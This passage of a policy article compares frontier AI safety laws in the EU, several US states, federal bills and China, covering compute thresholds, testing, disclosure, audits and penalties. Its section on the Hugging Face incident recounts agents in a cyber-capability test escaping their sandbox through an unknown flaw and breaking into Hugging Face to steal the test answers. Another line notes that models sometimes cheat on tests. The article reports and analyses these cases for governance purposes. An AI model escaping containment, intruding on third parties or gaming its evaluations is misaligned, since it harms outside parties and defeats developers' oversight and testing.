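| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the European Commission designates | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation |
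| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Same as California | Same as New York |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that pass tests of revenue and AI spending | $1 million per violation per day |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | $1 million per violation |
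| China's Interim Measures | In force | Public services able to influence public opinion | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension, and fines under other laws |

The penalties differ far more than the table suggests. Suppose a company with a yearly turnover of $10 billion expects to lose $20 million in sales if it publishes a bad result. A single $1 million penalty wouldn't persuade it to publish. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation, so withholding the result for 90 days could cost the company up to $90 million. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million.

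### What companies have to test

The EU requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using up-to-date methods, including attempts to make the models misbehave, and then to reduce the risks they find.

China also requires tests and sets pass marks. Before a company launches a chatbot that could influence public opinion, it must assess the service and register it with the authorities. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, from subversion of the state to discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. These tests mostly concern what a chatbot says, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

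The American state laws require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and then to follow it. A company therefore takes on less legal risk by promising less. If it promises to test a model's biological knowledge before every release, it breaks the law by skipping the test, but if it promises only to "consider" the test, it can do so and decide against it.

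That is a serious weakness because companies often write these documents in vague terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the 12 companies it studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps like pausing development. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate. According to the study, nobody has settled what would count as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53, either.

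New York requires slightly more. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while California's need only describe how it "approaches" them. New York's Department of Financial Services can also write additional rules. The FRONTIER Act would go further by giving a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks.

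### What the public sees, and who checks it

| Rules | Published | Given only to government | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework, model report and serious incidents | The Code requires them, with exceptions |
| California and New York | Framework and summaries of risk assessments and their results | Incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used them |
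| Illinois | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same | Yearly audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework, assessment results and a redacted audit report | Incidents, risks from internal use and unredacted versions of published documents | Yearly audit, plus an IVO for the largest developers |
| Great American AI Act | Safety reports before release | Incidents | Licensed IVO |
| China | A list of registered services | Test results | Optional |

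The EU gives officials the most information about tests but guarantees the public little. Under the Code, a company sends the AI Office a report on each model, covering its evaluations and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In California, the public gets a summary of the assessments and their results when a model is released, but a company that used no outside evaluators only has to say so.

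China's approach probably helps explain why Chinese companies publish so few results. By the end of March 2025 the authorities had registered 346 generative AI services, and registration requires a security assessment. Many of the releases that SemiAnalysis counted as having no published safety results may therefore come from companies that had sent officials some kind of test result.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Under the Senate's text, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

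However, the auditor mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law and followed its own framework, so a company whose framework demands little could still receive a clean report. The FRONTIER Act has a similar yearly audit but adds a stronger check for the largest developers. An IVO, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge at least every six months whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, and would send its report to the government and the company at the same time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) covers both compliance and adequacy in one review.

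The FRONTIER Act defines "adequate" as keeping risk low enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have to compare, for example, faster medical research with a small chance of an attack that kills thousands of people. Two competent IVOs could easily reach opposite conclusions.

### Where to set the threshold

Lawmakers want to cover dangerous models, but nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it. A company does know in advance roughly how much computing power it will use. A common estimate is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about

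6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the EU's threshold and below the American one. DeepSeek-V3 used only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It falls below both thresholds, although METR found it about as capable of dangerous autonomous work as an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Commission, unlike the American states, can designate such a model individually, using evidence such as benchmark scores and the number of business users.

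Financial thresholds then decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. The states look at revenue in the previous calendar year. The FRONTIER Act would use the previous three years, with a "large" developer having revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending. For "very large" developers, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. These three invented companies show the difference:

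| | Operations | Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | Duties under state laws | Duties under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company P | 3 × 10²⁶ | $100 million | $2 billion | Basic facts and incidents | Framework, risk results, yearly audit |
| Company Q | 3 × 10²⁶ | $600 million | $800 million | Framework and risk results, plus an audit in Illinois | Basic facts and incidents |
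| Company R | 5 × 10²⁴ | $2 billion | $3 billion | None | None |

The federal bill would treat P, a well-funded start-up with few customers, more strictly than the states do. Q earns more but spends less, so the bill would relieve it of most of its duties. The basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, contain no information about safety. States have little means of enforcing even these duties, because the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

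A high threshold spares small companies a cost they may struggle to bear, but it also leaves publication concentrated among large developers. SB 53 says in its opening findings that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore mainly makes an existing practice mandatory and the resulting reports more consistent, while adding few new publishers. The findings also say that smaller companies' models may eventually pose catastrophic risks, and that California may then need another law.

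A fixed threshold can also become outdated. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, so a company could reach that ability without having to report. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year and recommend changes. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, which looks like a mistake if training keeps getting more efficient.

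Lawmakers could instead give small companies a much lighter duty. They could require any company that releases a general-purpose model to state whether it ran safety tests, which ones, and who has the results. The statement would take an hour or two to prepare, and it would let outsiders distinguish a model that nobody tested from one whose developer kept the results private.

### Three hard cases

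A small company with 30 staff might train a model of 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and let anyone download it. Training it would take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the EU and American thresholds. The EU would still expect a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, but the AI Act excuses such open models from most other documentation. China's rules would apply if the company offered the public a chatbot in mainland China, though probably not if it only released the weights. None of the Western laws covered here would require the company to run a safety test.

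The state laws also don't cover a start-up that takes another developer's very large open model and trains it a little further, because California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, the required computing power. The start-up could remove all of the model's safeguards without having to tell anyone.

California requires no public report on a model that only its developer uses, because a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to someone else. The developer's framework must still cover the risks of internal use, and large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise, although it may be breaking its own framework. New York and Illinois have similar rules.

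The EU's duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the AI Act's preamble generally leaves out models used for purely internal processes. China's measures don't apply to organisations that offer no service to the public. The FRONTIER Act goes furthest in covering internal use, which its IVOs would examine. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

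The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, and the Commission can ultimately order a model's withdrawal. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. It would cover a Chinese company whose chatbot has users in New York City if the company met the computing and revenue thresholds.

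A fine is hard to collect from a company with no office or bank account in the country. If the model is open-weight, local firms that didn't develop it can host it themselves. Governments have more power over companies that want to keep selling in their market. China can have noncompliant foreign services blocked, and a developer that depends on European business customers has good reason to respond to the AI Office.

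### What the Hugging Face incident brought out

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the attack came from its own agents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the public accounts. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that block requests for such attacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

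It was the first known cyberattack that unreleased AI systems had carried out on their own, and OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report it. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. All three use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk actually causes harm, with mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage.
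- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt, so only the last category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena examine each of its parts. The agents broke out of their sandbox and cheated, but they may just have used every available means to solve the task, and the early public accounts didn't show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably didn't cover any deception. The hardest part to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk, because the financial damage was limited and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk a little.

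Deciding whether the law applied would therefore have required the facts that an incident report is supposed to supply. A report on California's form would also have contained very little: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. The state doesn't have to release such reports on request, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one. The EU's Code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, but it is debatable whether that covers an attack during internal testing.

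The public's information in July came from Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's voluntary summary. Neither settled how secure the sandbox had been, what instructions the agents had, how long the breach went unnoticed, or whether there had been earlier warning signs. A fuller account came later, when OpenAI chose to let outside investigators in. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but the victim, Hugging Face, had already gone public. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, no outsider could have noticed.

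Arnold and Llerena argue that companies should report events that would change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected dangerous abilities or security failures, even if nobody is hurt. They also want reports to cover unreleased models, which are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. They argue that agencies need the power to ask follow-up questions and to change the rules as they learn, and that agencies need to pass on what they are told. New York lets its office share summaries of internal risks with other government bodies, while the sharing provisions in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not those summaries.

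One objection is that a broad duty to report would send officials too many trivial reports, since models often cheat on difficult tests. The law could avoid most of these by requiring a report only when a model reaches a system outside the company's control or defeats a safeguard the company was relying on. This would cover the Hugging Face attack, which meets both conditions, but not a model that fakes a screenshot to pass a programming task.

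A more worrying objection is that companies might test less, or less realistically, if they had to report every surprise. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum standards for the assessments, so that a company couldn't avoid reporting by not looking for problems. They would also let companies send a brief notice first and the details after they had contained the problem, and combine some reports anonymously. Anonymity would help little after an attack this famous, but it could encourage companies to report near misses.

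The FRONTIER Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require companies to report stolen weights or loss of control within 72 hours, even if no one was killed or injured. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a developer whose agents escaped a sandbox could argue that it never lost control of them because staff were able to shut them down.

### Compliance so far

On paper, the leading developers have mostly done what SB 53 requires. For example, Anthropic published a framework written for the law shortly before it took effect, in December 2025. A system card counts as the report the law requires if it contains the necessary information, so companies that already issued one had to change little. It is therefore hard to tell how much of what they published in 2026 was due to the law.

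The first public dispute came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog that thinks a company has broken its promises can do little except complain. New York and Illinois also let only the state sue.

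Officials themselves have published almost nothing about compliance. California's first yearly summary of incidents is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. All three will contain only anonymized, combined data, so if a state receives only one or two reports in a year, its summary may have to leave out nearly everything of interest.

Without penalties, some companies have been late to publish safety documents they had voluntarily promised. xAI said in February 2025 that it would finalise its safety framework within three months, but missed that deadline by three months. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their report by the time they release a new frontier model, so a delay like Google's could now lead to a fine.

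Europe's Code of Practice was due by 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the AI Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Because the full reports go to the AI Office, outsiders can't easily count how many have arrived or judge how good they are.

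### Telling a real report from a formal one

A company can satisfy most of these laws with a document that tells readers very little. For example, Company A might promise to "apply appropriate safeguards where a model presents severe risk". Company B might promise not to release a model that completes more than 10% of a named set of cyberattack tasks until an outside team has spent 40 hours trying and failing to get round its filters. An auditor could tell if B broke its promise, but would struggle to show that A had broken its own, because A doesn't define "appropriate" or "severe".

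Readers can then compare the framework with the report. If the framework lists six tests and the report describes four, the company should explain what happened to the other two. The framework's date also matters. Under the state laws, a company that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so readers should look closely at any threshold raised just before a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation.

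Audit reports are more informative when auditors disclose what they couldn't see. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to describe any material limit on their access. Illinois's auditors must describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed, which may let a careful reader work out what was missing. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings should expire when those conditions change. For example, an audit provides little information about a model that the company has since retrained.

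The best sign that a company takes a test seriously is that it acts on the result, for example by delaying a release, adding a filter or correcting an earlier claim. A clean record over many reports may mean that the company is careful, or that its framework has no difficult requirements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that the second explanation is often plausible, since seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

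### Cost, immature standards and pre-emption

Developers usually complain first about cost. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the Great American AI Act's audits and data-sharing requirements. The direct cost is small for the companies these laws mainly cover. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of revenue at a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share at a larger one. Senior engineers' time and the risk of a leak may be a bigger burden than the auditor's fee. Cost is a much better argument against imposing the full set of duties on a company with 30 staff.

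Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to test these models well enough to write the tests into law. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for frontier AI. Kalkar and colleagues find that many of the American bills acknowledge this gap and use existing guidance to fill it. Brundage and colleagues support outside audits but warn that they could become a box-ticking exercise or lag behind the industry. This worry has influenced lawmakers in New York. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul criticised the original RAISE Act for lacking "adequate specificity", and the legislature then brought it closer to California's law.

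Companies can train their models to pass a known kind of test, so this objection is strong against fixed pass marks like China's. It has little force against a duty to publish which tests a company ran and what it found, because readers can discount a poor test if they know about it, and evaluators can improve on published methods. The FRONTIER Act falls between these approaches by having an official set minimum requirements and review them at least once a year.

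The last dispute is over who should make the rules. Companies dislike following a different law in each state. For example, California allows 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York allows 72 hours. But a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and the laws' definitions are almost identical. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws already work as a national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. California and New York can also accept a federal incident report in place of their own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

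Both federal proposals would override, or pre-empt, state law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the act's pre-emption could reach all three frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act is aimed at the same three laws. It would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting, but would leave in place their general laws, protections for children and rules on what their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue.

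The trade would probably increase disclosure by the largest developers. They would face an outside judgement of whether their safeguards are adequate, a broader duty to report incidents and much larger fines. Some mid-sized developers, such as Company Q, would have lighter publication duties than they do now. The change could also leave a gap between state and federal duties. The bill's framework and audit duties start a year after enactment, and its IVO assessments start up to a year after the government licenses the first IVO able to do them. If pre-emption took effect on enactment, developers could go a year without having to publish a framework under either state or federal law. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one that replaces it begins.
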